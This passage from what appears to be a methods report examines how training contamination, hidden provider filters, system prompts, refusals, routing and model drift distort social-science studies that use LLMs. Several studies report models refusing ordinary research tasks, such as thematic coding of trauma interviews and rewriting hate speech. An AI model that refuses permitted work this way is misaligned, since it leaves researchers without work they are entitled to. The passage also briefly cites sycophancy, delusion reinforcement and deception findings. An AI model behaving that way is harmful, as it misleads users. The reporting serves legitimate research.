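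None of these studies shows that post-training is responsible, since pretraining data could have the same effect. Some developers of open-weight models also publish the version from before instruction tuning. Researchers can run both versions to see which biases appear only in the later one, which is impossible with a closed model. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) starts from the versions of Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 released without instruction tuning to study how post-training changes the effects of leaked data.

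Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, trained two fairly small open-weight models on data from published experiments. The models' predicted answers were 12.1% and 13.2% closer to the distribution of human answers than GPT-4o's. If a company fine-tuned a closed model this way without disclosing it, researchers might conclude that LLMs learn human psychology from ordinary text, when this model had been trained on experiments.

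Refusals can also come from post-training. In Douven's study, Llama 3.1 8B at first refused 22.6% of the questions, and all the refused questions were politically sensitive. Douven ran the model locally, without a provider's filter, so the refusals came from the weights. Most disappeared when Douven added a short system message that presented the task as an academic exercise. Dropping the refusals instead would have removed mainly political questions from the data.

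### Checks for memorized material

Researchers have several ways to look for contamination, and few of the results are conclusive.

| Check | If it finds something | If it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Compare results on material from before and after the training cutoff | Better results on older material suggest memorization, unless that material was easier | Memorization probably made little difference, provided there was enough new material of similar difficulty |
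| Change details of an item | A lower score suggests that the model relied on the original wording, unless the new version is harder | The model didn't depend on the exact wording, but may have learned the content |
| Hide part of an item and ask for it | The model knows the item, if the hidden part is hard to guess | The model can't recall that part, but may recognize the item or know its answer |
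| Give the start of a text and ask for the rest | An exact continuation suggests that the text, or something close to it, was in the training data | The model may have learned from the text without being able to recite it |
| Infer membership in the training data from the model's probabilities | Weak evidence that the text was there | Weak evidence that it wasn't |
| Search the training data of a fully open model | The text was there, with unknown effect | No exact copy was there, though a paraphrase may have been |

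Researchers can do the first check by keeping the model and finding newer material, or by keeping the material and finding older models. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) used a wave of a US household survey released in October 2024, 18 months after the cutoff of the GPT-4 model it tested. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* used the second method, comparing versions of Claude and Llama from before and after the publication of the survey it used.

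A model's stated training cutoff may mislead because it usually applies to pretraining, as *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) explains, and developers may use later material in post-training. Test material that appeared after the model's release is safer, as long as the provider doesn't update the model.

For the newest models, little test material dates from after the training cutoff. *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, found that 14 of 15 models did at least as well on items from after their cutoff as on older ones. However, GPT-5.4 had only three items from after its cutoff, so a single answer changed its accuracy on them by 33 percentage points. *SGAnalog* (2026), a test on electronic circuits, had no items from after Claude Opus 5's cutoff.

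Even a comparison with enough items may be ambiguous. In *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), GPT-4.1's hit rate was 0.744 for periods its training data might have covered and 0.728 for later ones. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.053 to 0.085, which is consistent with either no effect or a sizable one. The authors declined to call their test free of contamination, partly because the number of papers also differed between the periods.

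In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) hid the most informative word in each item of four psychological questionnaires. GPT-5 supplied the right word 79% of the time, and the average for 21 models was 39%. A model might guess some of these words without having seen the questionnaires, so interpreting the figures requires comparison with a model that had never seen them. Han and colleagues know of no good way to approximate such a model.

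They had a baseline for another task, in which models wrote out an item from only the questionnaire's name and the item's number. The models' answers had an average similarity of 0.31 to the real items, while a plain definition of the trait that each item measures scored 0.32. GPT-5 scored 0.56 and clearly remembered some of the wording, but the average is no evidence that most models did. A test for memorization works better when it hides something arbitrary. *SGAnalog* hides the internal names in its circuits, which a model can reproduce only if it has memorized them or looked them up.

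Completion tests, which check whether a model can continue a text word for word, work best when the text could easily have continued differently. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives an example from a set of school math problems. If a model is given only "Jerica is" and continues with "twice Louis' age", the problem was very likely in its training data. But a match doesn't prove that the exact text was there. In one experiment in *Train Once, Answer All*, the small OLMo model completed 74.4% of the sequences word for word, although they had not appeared in that form in its training data.

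Researchers can also test whether a model has memorized a study's findings. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) gave the model each study's reference and main claim, but no data, and asked it for the effect size. It flagged the study if the model's answer was within 0.05 standard deviations of the published effect. Some of these matches would be lucky guesses, since many effects in social science fall in a narrow range.

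Membership tests assume that a model assigns unusually high probabilities to text from its training data. They need probabilities for text the researcher chooses, which closed models don't return. The tests can be run on models with open weights, but they are unreliable. *Critical Confabulation* (2025) cites studies in which they often did no better than random guessing. The paper therefore used OLMo 2, a fully open model, and searched the model's entire public training set for every sentence of the paper's material. This made it possible to compare the model's behavior on sentences in the training set with its behavior on the others, which is more informative than counting matches.

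Even this search can miss relevant material. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists what can remain after exact copies are removed, including paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions and synthetic data. With a closed model, the researcher can't search the training data at all. The model may also have been exposed to the material in post-training, or an output filter may stop it from reciting memorized text. A negative result then shows only that one method of eliciting that text failed.

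Avoiding contamination is often easier than ruling it out. Forecasters can record the model's answers before the event, as Schoenegger and colleagues did in a tournament that Douven describes. For historical forecasts, *DatedGPT* (2026) offers models trained from scratch with a separate cutoff for each year from 2013 to 2024, though they are small, at 1.3 billion weights. The incivility researchers can code their own 500 posts and keep the labels off the internet until the model has finished. The model's training data may still include reactions to a famous insult, so they should also compare its accuracy on well-known and obscure posts, separately for each party.

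### What developers disclose

Better disclosure would make many of these tests unnecessary. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined how much developers of open-weight models reveal in their technical reports. The sample was 40 of the 64 reports linked from a widely used software library's documentation, drawn at random within each period. Two LLMs coded every report and a third settled disagreements. A script confirmed that the quotation behind each code existed, but no human has checked the coding.

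| Disclosed in the report | Reports out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Data mixture, in enough detail for someone else to rebuild it | 2 |
| Number of training tokens | 29 |
| Computing power used | 12 |
| All three | 1 |

The first number is the least certain, because the two coders agreed poorly on it (a kappa of 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). It also covers only what the reports disclose, so OLMo's report got the lowest grade for its data mixture even though AI2 publishes the training data. On the other hand, the sample leaves out 80 model designs whose documentation links to no paper, and Türkoğlu considers these the least documented.

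Token counts, computing power and a full description of the data mixture are not enough for a contamination check. The first two don't show whether a particular survey was in the training data, and the description helps only if the researcher can get the same files and search them.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores companies on what they disclose about their leading models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in the May 2024 edition to about 40 in the next edition, in December 2025, when training data was among the weakest areas. The index is useful for comparing companies, but a company can earn a point for describing its data sources without releasing the data.

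The European Union's AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content since August 2025. Under the Commission's template, providers name large public datasets, list the most heavily crawled web domains, and state whether they used data from users or other AI models. If the summary names a public dataset, a researcher can search it for a study's survey, which could confirm a suspicion that the model was trained on it. But the summary can't show that the survey was absent from the training data, because a domain name doesn't show which pages the provider kept, and the list omits smaller sites. To check for contamination, researchers need the training documents or a way to search them.

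### A four-part standard for AI discoveries

Contamination is especially awkward when someone credits an AI with a discovery, because the model may have found the idea in an obscure paper. In a proposal from January 2026, revised in June, Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, argues that such a discovery should count as scientifically valid only if four things are public:

1. the exact code used to train the model
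2. the full training data, indexed and searchable
3. the model's architecture and weights
4. the full log of prompts and responses that led to the discovery

Mossel's argument rests on Karl Popper's principle that a scientific claim must be open to refutation. If the training data is secret, nobody can refute the claim that an idea was new to the model. If the model changes, even the original team may be unable to repeat the result. Without the transcript, readers can't tell how much the human contributed.

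The standard is too broad as a test of whether a discovery is valid. A formally checked proof is correct whatever text the model had processed, so OpenAI's 722 manuscripts could fail the first three requirements and still contain true theorems. The standard makes more sense as a test of whether the AI deserves the credit, though its four parts differ in how feasible and useful they are for that purpose.

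The transcript is the easiest to provide. Mossel asks for all the chats involved, since many services carry summaries from one chat to the next. The requirement should also cover failed attempts, which a log of what led to the discovery leaves out. Mossel elsewhere says readers need them to judge how much the AI helped. Sharing weights is practical for open-weight models, but many companies won't release the weights of their strongest models. Training code adds less, because hardly anyone could use it to rebuild the model.

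Mossel calls training data perhaps the most important part and notes that none of the major commercial LLMs makes it public. Mossel cites IBM's Granite models as the exception, since their data, training procedure and weights are all public. A discovery made with Granite or OLMo could meet the whole standard today, but not one made with a leading closed model. Companies are unlikely to publish all their training data because of the legal risks.

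Searching the training data could show that an idea wasn't new but couldn't prove that it was, because, as Mossel acknowledges, the same idea may appear in another formulation or language. A company could still allow most of the useful searches without publishing the data if it let independent researchers query an index of it, including the post-training data, and report what they find. Until companies do this, an author who used a closed model can publish the transcripts and failed attempts, search the literature for earlier versions of the idea, and say that the model may have been trained on one.

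## System prompts, safety filters and other hidden steps around the model

Training data and fine-tuning shape a model before a researcher uses it. Providers also run hidden steps on their servers during each request, and these can differ between two people using the same model on the same day. The chat interface (the provider's website or app) usually adds more of these steps than the API does.

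| Hidden step | In the chat interface | Through the API |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's system prompt | Present in most products | Researchers write their own, but can't tell whether the provider adds more |
| Input and output filters | Yes | Yes, sometimes with a stated reason for stopping |
| Routing between models | Automatic in some products | The researcher names the model, but fallback options and routing services can change it |
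| Hidden reasoning | Yes, with many models | Yes, and the researcher can often set how much |
| Web search | Often on, and not always possible to turn off | Only if the researcher turns it on |
| Memory of earlier sessions | Yes, unless the user turns it off | None, unless the script sends earlier exchanges again |

### How each step can change a result

Instructions in a system prompt can influence a model more than the same words in a user's message. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) told six commercial models about the user's demographic group, in either the system prompt or the user's message, and asked them to describe other groups. All six models gave more biased descriptions when the information was in the system prompt. The researchers wrote these system prompts themselves, so the experiment can't show what the providers' own prompts do.

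Anthropic has published system prompts for its chat products since August 2024 (Willison, 2024). According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, updates to them do not apply to the API. For current models, the company publishes only one version, used in some chats with web search off. Chats with web search on use other, unpublished versions. Most companies disclose even less. As far as Michaelov and colleagues know, the great majority of closed chat models have system prompts that their providers neither show nor document.

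When Claude Opus 4.7 came out in April 2026, its chat system prompt gained instructions to answer more concisely and to guard against demands for yes-or-no answers on contested topics, according to a summary on daily.dev. A researcher who pasted political posts into the chat window and asked for one-word labels might have got different answers after that, and couldn't have told whether the new prompt or the new model was responsible.

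Filters operate in both places. On several current Claude models, separate classifiers can decline a request. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the API then returns a normal response with the stop reason "refusal" and a category, not an error. A script that checks only for errors will count this as a success, and a poorly written parser will store it as "civil". The classifiers can also stop an answer partway through, according to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, and the remaining fragment may look like a label. This matters especially for biomedical researchers because one category covers biology and harmless work can trigger it too, as Spokes Wiki's *Claude API — Refusals and Fallback* (2026) notes.

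Sometimes a filter makes a task impossible. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) tried to use Gemini to judge how far chatbots' answers held back information, but its API blocked every attempt.

Two providers' filters may also remove different texts from the same study. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes compared seven systems for detecting hate speech and found that they disagreed about identical content. Their employer, the Annenberg School for Communication, reports that the disagreement was especially large for some demographic groups. One of the seven was OpenAI's moderation tool, which also filters hate speech in ChatGPT, according to *Lost in Moderation* (2025).

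With automatic routing, the provider chooses which model answers. *The invisible orchestrator* (Sampaio, 2025) describes how ChatGPT-5 sends simple requests to a small, fast model and complex ones to models that need more computing time. In a labelling study, short and long posts might then go to different models with different error rates. Sampaio also points out that the three most widely used programs for qualitative analysis (NVivo, Atlas.ti and MAXQDA) now run on GPT models, but their makers don't say exactly which, so users can't name the model that coded their interviews.

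Safety filters can also change which model answers. When a filter flags a request in Claude's chat app, the app may pass it to a less capable model, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains. On the API, the researcher has to set up this fallback. *Fallbacks*, from the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its testing software, notes that it works only on Anthropic's own API, not when the same model is used through Amazon, Microsoft or Google. The same script can therefore return a label from a second model on one service and a refusal on another.

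Routing can determine which cases enter a study. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) sent 50 patients' questions to ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT for medical questions, but it activated for only 42. The other eight all concerned someone else's health, so the results don't cover people asking on behalf of a child or parent.

Many models write out reasoning before they answer, and providers may hide it. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked models to rate the scientific credibility of a pseudo-scientific claim about ethnic groups and migration from 0 to 100. Through the API, Grok 4.1 Fast gave it an average of 75.0 without reasoning and 48.8 with it, and the ratings with reasoning varied much more between runs. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*,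 found that the amount of reasoning made little difference on two standard tests. Perhaps reasoning matters more for judgments with no answer key, but two studies are too few to tell. Researchers can't turn reasoning off in some models. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists that model's reasoning as "always on".

The answers of a model with web search depend partly on what it finds that day. Pu and colleagues put the same health questions to GPT-5.4 three times. Even through the same interface, two answers to a question had on average only 17–18% of their combined cited webpages in common. Search can also undo precautions against contamination, because the model may find labels online that weren't in its training data. Wang and colleagues could turn search off in ChatGPT and Claude, but in Gemini they could only ask the model not to use it.

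Memory features carry information from one chat session into another. If researchers have discussed their hypothesis in the same account, the model may draw on that conversation when it labels posts or plays a survey respondent. API calls are separate unless the script resends earlier exchanges, which can be part of the design. In one condition of *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), each new prompt included the simulated participant's own previous trials.

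### Refusals are data missing not at random

Safety filters are designed to detect harmful content, which is often what the study measures. Statisticians call the resulting gaps data missing not at random, meaning that the chance of a value being missing depends on the value itself. Dropping the refused texts can therefore bias the results, whereas if refusals were random it would only reduce precision.

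Suppose a researcher uses a model to measure how common hate speech is among 1,000 texts, of which 200 are hateful. The model correctly labels every text for which it returns an answer, but a filter blocks 30% of the hateful texts (60) and 1% of the rest (8). Of the 932 texts that remain, 140 are hateful, so the measured prevalence is 15% instead of 20%.

More generally, let p be the true share of hateful texts, and let the filter block a share a of the hateful texts and a share b of the others. After dropping the refusals, the researcher measures

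p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)]

This equals p only if a and b are equal. A researcher can't detect the bias from the overall refusal rate, 6.8% in the example, because a filter that blocked 6.8% of each kind of text would produce the same rate without causing bias. An accuracy check won't reveal it either if the researcher draws the hand-coded sample from the answered texts, since the model gets all of those right.

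The table compares four ways to handle the refusals. The last column assumes a less selective filter, which blocks 30% of the hateful texts and 10% of the others, for a total of 140 texts.

| Treatment of refusals | Estimate if the filter blocks 1% of harmless texts | Estimate if it blocks 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 15.0% | 16.3% |
| Code them as not hateful | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| Code them as hateful | 20.8% | 28.0% |
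| Send them to human coders | 20.0% | 20.0% |

Coding refusals as hateful works fairly well with the precise filter and badly with the clumsy one, and researchers don't know in advance which kind the provider uses. Accurate human coding gives the right figure in both cases, and a random sample of the refused texts can be enough. If coders read 34 of the 68 and find 30 hateful, the best estimate for all 68 is 60. Researchers who can't pay for any coding can still report the second and third rows as limits, because the true value must lie between them if the other labels are right.

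Several recent studies have found that models refuse more often on particular kinds of text. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on rewriting hate speech to remove the hate. The models refused more often when the text was more toxic or targeted nationality, religion or political ideology, while swear words made little difference. In a study that compares hostility towards different groups, such refusals could create or hide a difference.

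Studies commonly drop model refusals from their data. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), in which LLMs edited social media posts, reports each model's refusal rate and removes the refusals "to avoid biasing our results". Since the models refused to edit some posts that contained hate speech or other offensive content, removing the refusals may have made the remaining sample milder than the original.

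*Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) tested both dropping refusals and keeping them. The researchers gave three small open-weight models prompts about Americans and North Koreans with mental health conditions and collected 720 answers. All 154 confirmed refusals came from one model, Llama 3.1. On questions about social situations, such as renting out a room, it refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. On questions about what action to take, it refused 58 prompts about North Koreans and 33 about Americans.

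An audit that drops these refusals misses the unequal treatment. Scoring them with the usual bias-detection tools didn't help, because most of the tools that could tell biased answers from unbiased ones rated a polite refusal as unbiased. With refusals excluded, one LLM judge flagged answers about North Koreans as biased 2.38 times as often as answers about Americans. With refusals included, the ratio fell to 2.03, so refusing more questions about North Koreans made Llama look less biased against them. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting refusal rates by group as a separate result.

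Refusals can seriously hamper qualitative research. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) had two Llama models list themes in interviews with 21 Black men who had survived firearm violence. The models ran on university servers, without a provider's filter, but still refused 44% of requests on average across 118 experiments. The refusals were often over descriptions of violence, sex and race, although the original study was partly about violence and sexual behavior. The models almost always refused when the text included a racial slur that the men used without hostility.

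Zhu and colleagues found no correlation between the refusal rate and the share of the human coders' themes that the models identified. However, the models got credit for finding a theme in just one interview, so refusals could make them miss it in most of the others without lowering their scores. Refusals would be more damaging in a study that counted how many men mentioned each theme.

### The same model through the API and the chat interface

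Researchers often test a model through the API and draw conclusions about what chatbot users see. Wang and colleagues sent identical questions from nine benchmarks to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chat interface. They turned off memory, used a fresh browser session for each chat, submitted the API and chat requests within seconds of each other and repeated each question five times. The API answers were more accurate by 3.4 percentage points on average and more consistent. The ranking of two models reversed on a test of social bias, where GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% against 91.5%) but lower in the chat interface (90.8% against 93.9%).

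The team then tried to reproduce the chat results through the API by adding system prompts that had circulated publicly. This brought the consistency of the answers close to the chat level, but the average gap in accuracy fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. These gaps are larger than 3.4 points mainly because they are averages of absolute differences, regardless of which interface did better. Changing the temperature didn't help either. The circulated prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, and the two interfaces may have run different versions of the model, so the cause remains unknown.

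Other comparisons also find differences between chat interfaces and APIs, but not always in the same direction. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt and colleagues sent 100 sensitive statements to Gemini and ChatGPT. GPT-4o, as judge, found moderation in 18% of each chatbot's web answers, compared with 9% of Gemini's API answers and 13% of ChatGPT's. A separate classifier found it in 82% of web answers and 58% of API answers, so the direction of the difference is more trustworthy than its size. By contrast, *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) reports that seven models gave more hostile answers to personality questionnaires in the chat interface.

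In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 long conversations with a simulated user who expressed delusional or conspiratorial ideas. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior, such as flattering the user and reinforcing delusions, through the API as in the chat interface. GPT-5 did somewhat worse in the chat interface. The team reached the API through a routing service, which may explain part of the difference.

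Scarso and colleagues report the largest gap between API and web answers. In February 2026, Grok 4.1 Fast rated the pseudo-scientific claim 75 through the API but gave it zero in 13 of 15 web answers. Claude Opus 4.1 had earlier rated the claim 25 every time through the API, but in all 15 web sessions it refused to give a rating.

In Pu and colleagues' study, the API and chat answers differed mostly in length, formatting and whether they invited the user to continue, and less in medical content. For GPT-5.3, the overlap in medical concepts was 0.615 between the API and ChatGPT, compared with 0.653 between repeated answers from the same interface. Several of the style differences reversed with GPT-5.4, so no fixed correction can turn an API result into a result about chatbot users.

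This problem affects a labelling study less if the study checks its labels against a hand-coded sample from the same run. The difference between the chat window and the API still matters if the team labelled some posts with each, or if the paper recommends the chatbot to other researchers.

### Looking for hidden effects

Researchers can't see most of these steps, but they can avoid some and look for signs of others. In the incivility study, they could do this in four stages.

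1. Call the provider's own API with a separate request for each post, and leave memory, web search and fallback models off. Record the researcher's system prompt, even if it is empty. Scarso and colleagues gave up on a routing service after its ratings differed by as much as 10 points from those of the providers' own APIs. The GUIDE-LLM checklist, by Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, asks authors to report the access mode, any memory between sessions and any system-wide instructions.
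2. Save each raw answer with its stop reason, refusal category and the name of the model that answered. Count errors, blocked requests, truncated answers and refusals in the text separately, then break the counts down by party. Check the refusal counter by hand. Kashif and colleagues' first version missed 20 refusals because it didn't recognize a curly apostrophe in "can't", which would have reduced one ratio between the two nationalities from 1.76 to 1.15.
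3. Send a fixed set of perhaps 200 posts through both the API and the chat interface, several times each, during the same hours. Use a new session each time and the same parser for all answers. The interfaces matter only if answers differ more between them than between repeated runs on one of them. Terms of service may forbid automated use of the chat interface, in which case someone has to enter the posts by hand.
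4. Label all the posts with an open-weight model on the researcher's own machine. If it labels 60% of the posts that the closed model refused as uncivil, but only 10% of the others, dropping the refusals is clearly unsafe. Human coders should check a sample of the refused posts, since the open-weight model may make mistakes or refuse some of them too.

Even after all four stages, the researcher won't know which hidden step caused a difference between the interfaces, or whether both ran the same version of the model. Comparing the closed model with the open-weight one doesn't isolate the filter's effect either, because the two models also differ in their training.

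Effects are hardest to detect when the answer still looks normal. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, collected more than 700,000 replies to sensitive questions from 15 models, in 13 languages and from 12 locations. They found evasive or otherwise softened answers in 14.3% of German contexts and 24.9% of Zulu ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated its answers to German political statements 74% more often when requests came from India than when they came from Brazil. A team that sends all its requests from one office would not notice such differences. If the prompt allows only "civil" or "uncivil", a model that would otherwise have been evasive may return one of the two, leaving nothing unusual in the log.

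### What providers could disclose

One reason for secrecy is to prevent misuse, since people who know exactly what a filter looks for can evade it more easily. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. The other main reason is competition. Michaelov and colleagues link the growing scarcity of information about these systems to companies' efforts to preserve their competitive advantages. Some of Anthropic's filters also protect its competitive position by blocking attempts to extract a model's hidden reasoning or to train a rival model on its answers.

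The risk of misuse is a stronger reason for keeping filters secret than for keeping system prompts secret. ITPro reported warnings that criminals might benefit from Anthropic publishing its system prompts, but judged that publication had not significantly increased the threat.

Researchers could learn much of what they need without seeing the system prompt's text or the filters' rules. A provider could attach a record to each answer that gives the version numbers of the system prompt and filters, names the model that answered, and shows whether the service used web search or memory and whether it blocked anything. Anthropic's stop reasons and refusal categories already supply part of this. With the version numbers, the incivility team could confirm that all 10,000 posts went through the same steps, and a later team could check whether its rerun went through them too. Sampaio asks for a similar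 log of the route each request takes.

Researchers studying chatbots need more than a log, because they have to recreate what users experience. Pu and colleagues cite a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT tailored its health answers to a user's religion and didn't recommend immediate care for a pulmonary embolism. The standard API can't reproduce that kind of personalization. Pu and colleagues want regulators to make developers of consumer health AI offer researchers an API that matches the product people use. Companies wouldn't have to publish their prompts or filters, but researchers would have to trust them to keep the research version identical to the public one.

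## Models that change or are withdrawn

A provider can document every filter and system prompt and still replace the model behind them. If a reader tries to reproduce the incivility study a year after the team labelled its posts, the model's name may point to a newer version, the same version may run differently, or the provider may have retired the model.

Many model names, such as those ending in "latest", are aliases that the provider moves from one version to the next. If the alias has moved, a rerun finishes without an error but returns a different model's labels. The reader has then tested whether the finding holds for another model, probably without noticing, and has not reproduced the original result. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under one such name, two months apart,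 and the balance of harmful to helpful behavior in long conversations had reversed. Providers also redirect names that look fixed. On October 8, 2026, Google began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash, as Facchini reports in *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026). The company announced this in its changelog, but the model's answers did not indicate that requests had been redirected.

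A provider may change how a model runs even if its version stays the same, which Facchini calls version drift. Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 on July 1, 2026 with unchanged weights and a new safety filter, and OpenAI's documentation says that infrastructure changes, made a few times a year, can alter the same model's output. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) point out in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* that when a rerun fails, the reader can't tell whether the original claim was wrong, the two teams' methods differed, or the system changed.

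Requests to a retired model return an error, so readers know they can't reproduce the study with it. They can run the study on a successor, which tests whether the findings are robust to a change of model, or audit whatever outputs the team archived.

### Evidence of change under one name

The best-known early evidence is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven kinds of task. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5 became much better at it. GPT-4 also answered fewer opinion surveys and sensitive questions, and both models made more formatting mistakes when writing code. In a labelling study, the last two changes would appear as more refusals and more answers the parser can't read.

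Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) replied that they had found no evidence of lost capability. They said the models now responded differently to certain prompts, so users needed slightly different prompts to get the same capability. For example, suppose a model can't test for primes and answers "prime" by default. If an update changes its default answer to "composite", its score on a list made up mostly of primes will fall sharply, although it has lost no ability.

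This is a good objection to the claim that GPT-4 had become worse at mathematics, but it doesn't help someone rerunning a study, because a faithful rerun uses the original prompt and so gets the new behavior. Michaelov and colleagues note that neither version of GPT-3.5 is still available, so nobody can settle that part of the dispute by running the models again.

Facchini found that results can change even with a model version that has a date in its name, which should be safer than one without. Facchini asked GPT-4.1's April 2025 version how much to invest in a startup, varying only the founder's name and university. The same 5,400 requests, character for character, were sent on September 14, 2025 and exactly a year later. Founders from elite universities got more money both times, but their advantage shrank from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations. The advantage of French names over White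 American ones fell from 0.30 to zero.

Taken together, the nine effects that Facchini measured differed significantly between the two dates (p = 0.005), though no single effect did under the strictest correction for multiple tests. Another run five weeks later gave an elite advantage of 0.38, so ordinary variation between runs probably doesn't explain the whole change. However, the 2025 script didn't store the name of the model that answered, and nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the company changed the model itself or how it served the model.

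OpenAI's older programming interface returns a "system fingerprint" with each answer, a code that is supposed to identify the configuration that produced it. From March to May 2026, Ristea and Mavroudis repeatedly sent one fixed prompt to six model names, four of them dated versions, and collected 69,600 of these codes. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different codes, and the most common code never accounted for more than 19% of a name's answers. These figures show that a dated name doesn't identify a single configuration. They don't show how much the models' behavior varied, because a new code needn't mean a different answer and OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what the codes cover. OpenAI has since marked the fingerprint field as deprecated and left it out of its newer interface.

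### What providers promise

Facchini also analyzed the documentation and contracts of five model developers and one hosting company as they stood on October 29, 2026. Four of the six companies document aliases, and Mistral warns that users of an alias can receive changes without notice. Four offer fixed versions, but only Anthropic promises without restrictions that a fixed version will stay the same. Its promise does not cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings.

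| Company | Stated notice before retirement | Recent case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 for specialized variants; about 2 weeks for previews | GPT-4.1 (April 2025 version): 3 months, shutdown on January 14, 2027 |
| Mistral | 6 months; 1 month for models not in general release | Mistral Large (November 2024 version): 3 months, retired on May 31, 2026 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1: active, no retirement before September 1, 2027 |
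| Google | None for stable versions; 2 weeks for previews | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 3.5 months, shut down on June 1, 2026 |
| Together AI (host) | 2 to 3 weeks; 3 days for redirects | DeepSeek-V3.1: removed from its shared service on May 14, 2026 |

OpenAI and Mistral both gave half the notice stated in their own policies. Customers have little recourse, because no contract guarantees a stable model and every contract lets the provider change or discontinue the service. Anthropic's 60-day notice period appears in its documentation, which it can edit at any time, but not in its commercial terms.

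Even six months is short compared with the time a paper takes to appear. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, collected 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of 5,242 biomedical papers. In 42% of the mentions, the provider had already retired the model when the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. A third of the papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5 appeared after its retirement. The 42% is probably too low, since it treats models without an announced retirement date, such as GPT-4o, as if they would last. (GPT-4o is also the model that Wolfrath and colleagues used to extract the names.)

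Researchers also move on from models quickly. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) tracked the use of 62 models across 108,000 papers. Use of models released before 2020 grew over three to four years, while use of those released after 2022 peaked within one or two.

Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its models for as long as the company exists. A study that used a retired model might therefore still be reproduced later, but keeping the weights doesn't commit a company to letting outsiders run them. Under the contracts Facchini read, researchers can use a retired model only if the provider chooses to let them.

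### How long a finding about models lasts

Once a model is withdrawn, people apply what researchers learned about it to its successors. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) tested how well this works by repeating the setups of 50 widely cited findings about LLMs on 20 models from eight developers. The findings had appeared between late 2022 and late 2025. The models dated from July 2024 to September 2026 and included small and large, open and closed ones.

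For each finding, they divided the effect in every model by the effect in the original paper, so 1 means equally strong and 0 means gone. They then fitted a trend line to these ratios over the models' release dates and took its value on September 30, 2026. A finding counted as expired if that value was 0.2 or less. Some individual models may still show an expired effect strongly, because the classification depends on the trend.

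| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, missing facts in the middle of long texts, inventing citations, giving up correct answers when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Social biases, LLM judges' preference for longer answers, invented names of software packages, susceptibility to jailbreaks |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | Mostly preferences and judgments |
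| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | LLM judges' preference for their own output, praise that follows the user's preference, random numbers that aren't evenly spread |

Findings of capability failures expired most often. In 2023, Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the citations in ChatGPT's short literature reviews were fake. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented any. Six of eleven findings about sycophancy and deception had also expired, as had five of nine about reasoning. One finding reversed, and models now appear to prefer human-written abstracts to AI-written ones.

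The expired effects lasted about 16 months on average, according to Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report on the study. The shortest-lived effect, reasoning too long about simple arithmetic, disappeared within six weeks. A tendency to describe Black women stereotypically as resilient lasted more than three years.

The 44% figure doesn't apply to all research on LLMs. Widely cited findings often describe embarrassing failures, which developers have a strong incentive to fix. In addition, the baseline is the effect reported in the original paper, so if that paper overestimated the effect, the finding will seem to have weakened even if the models never changed.

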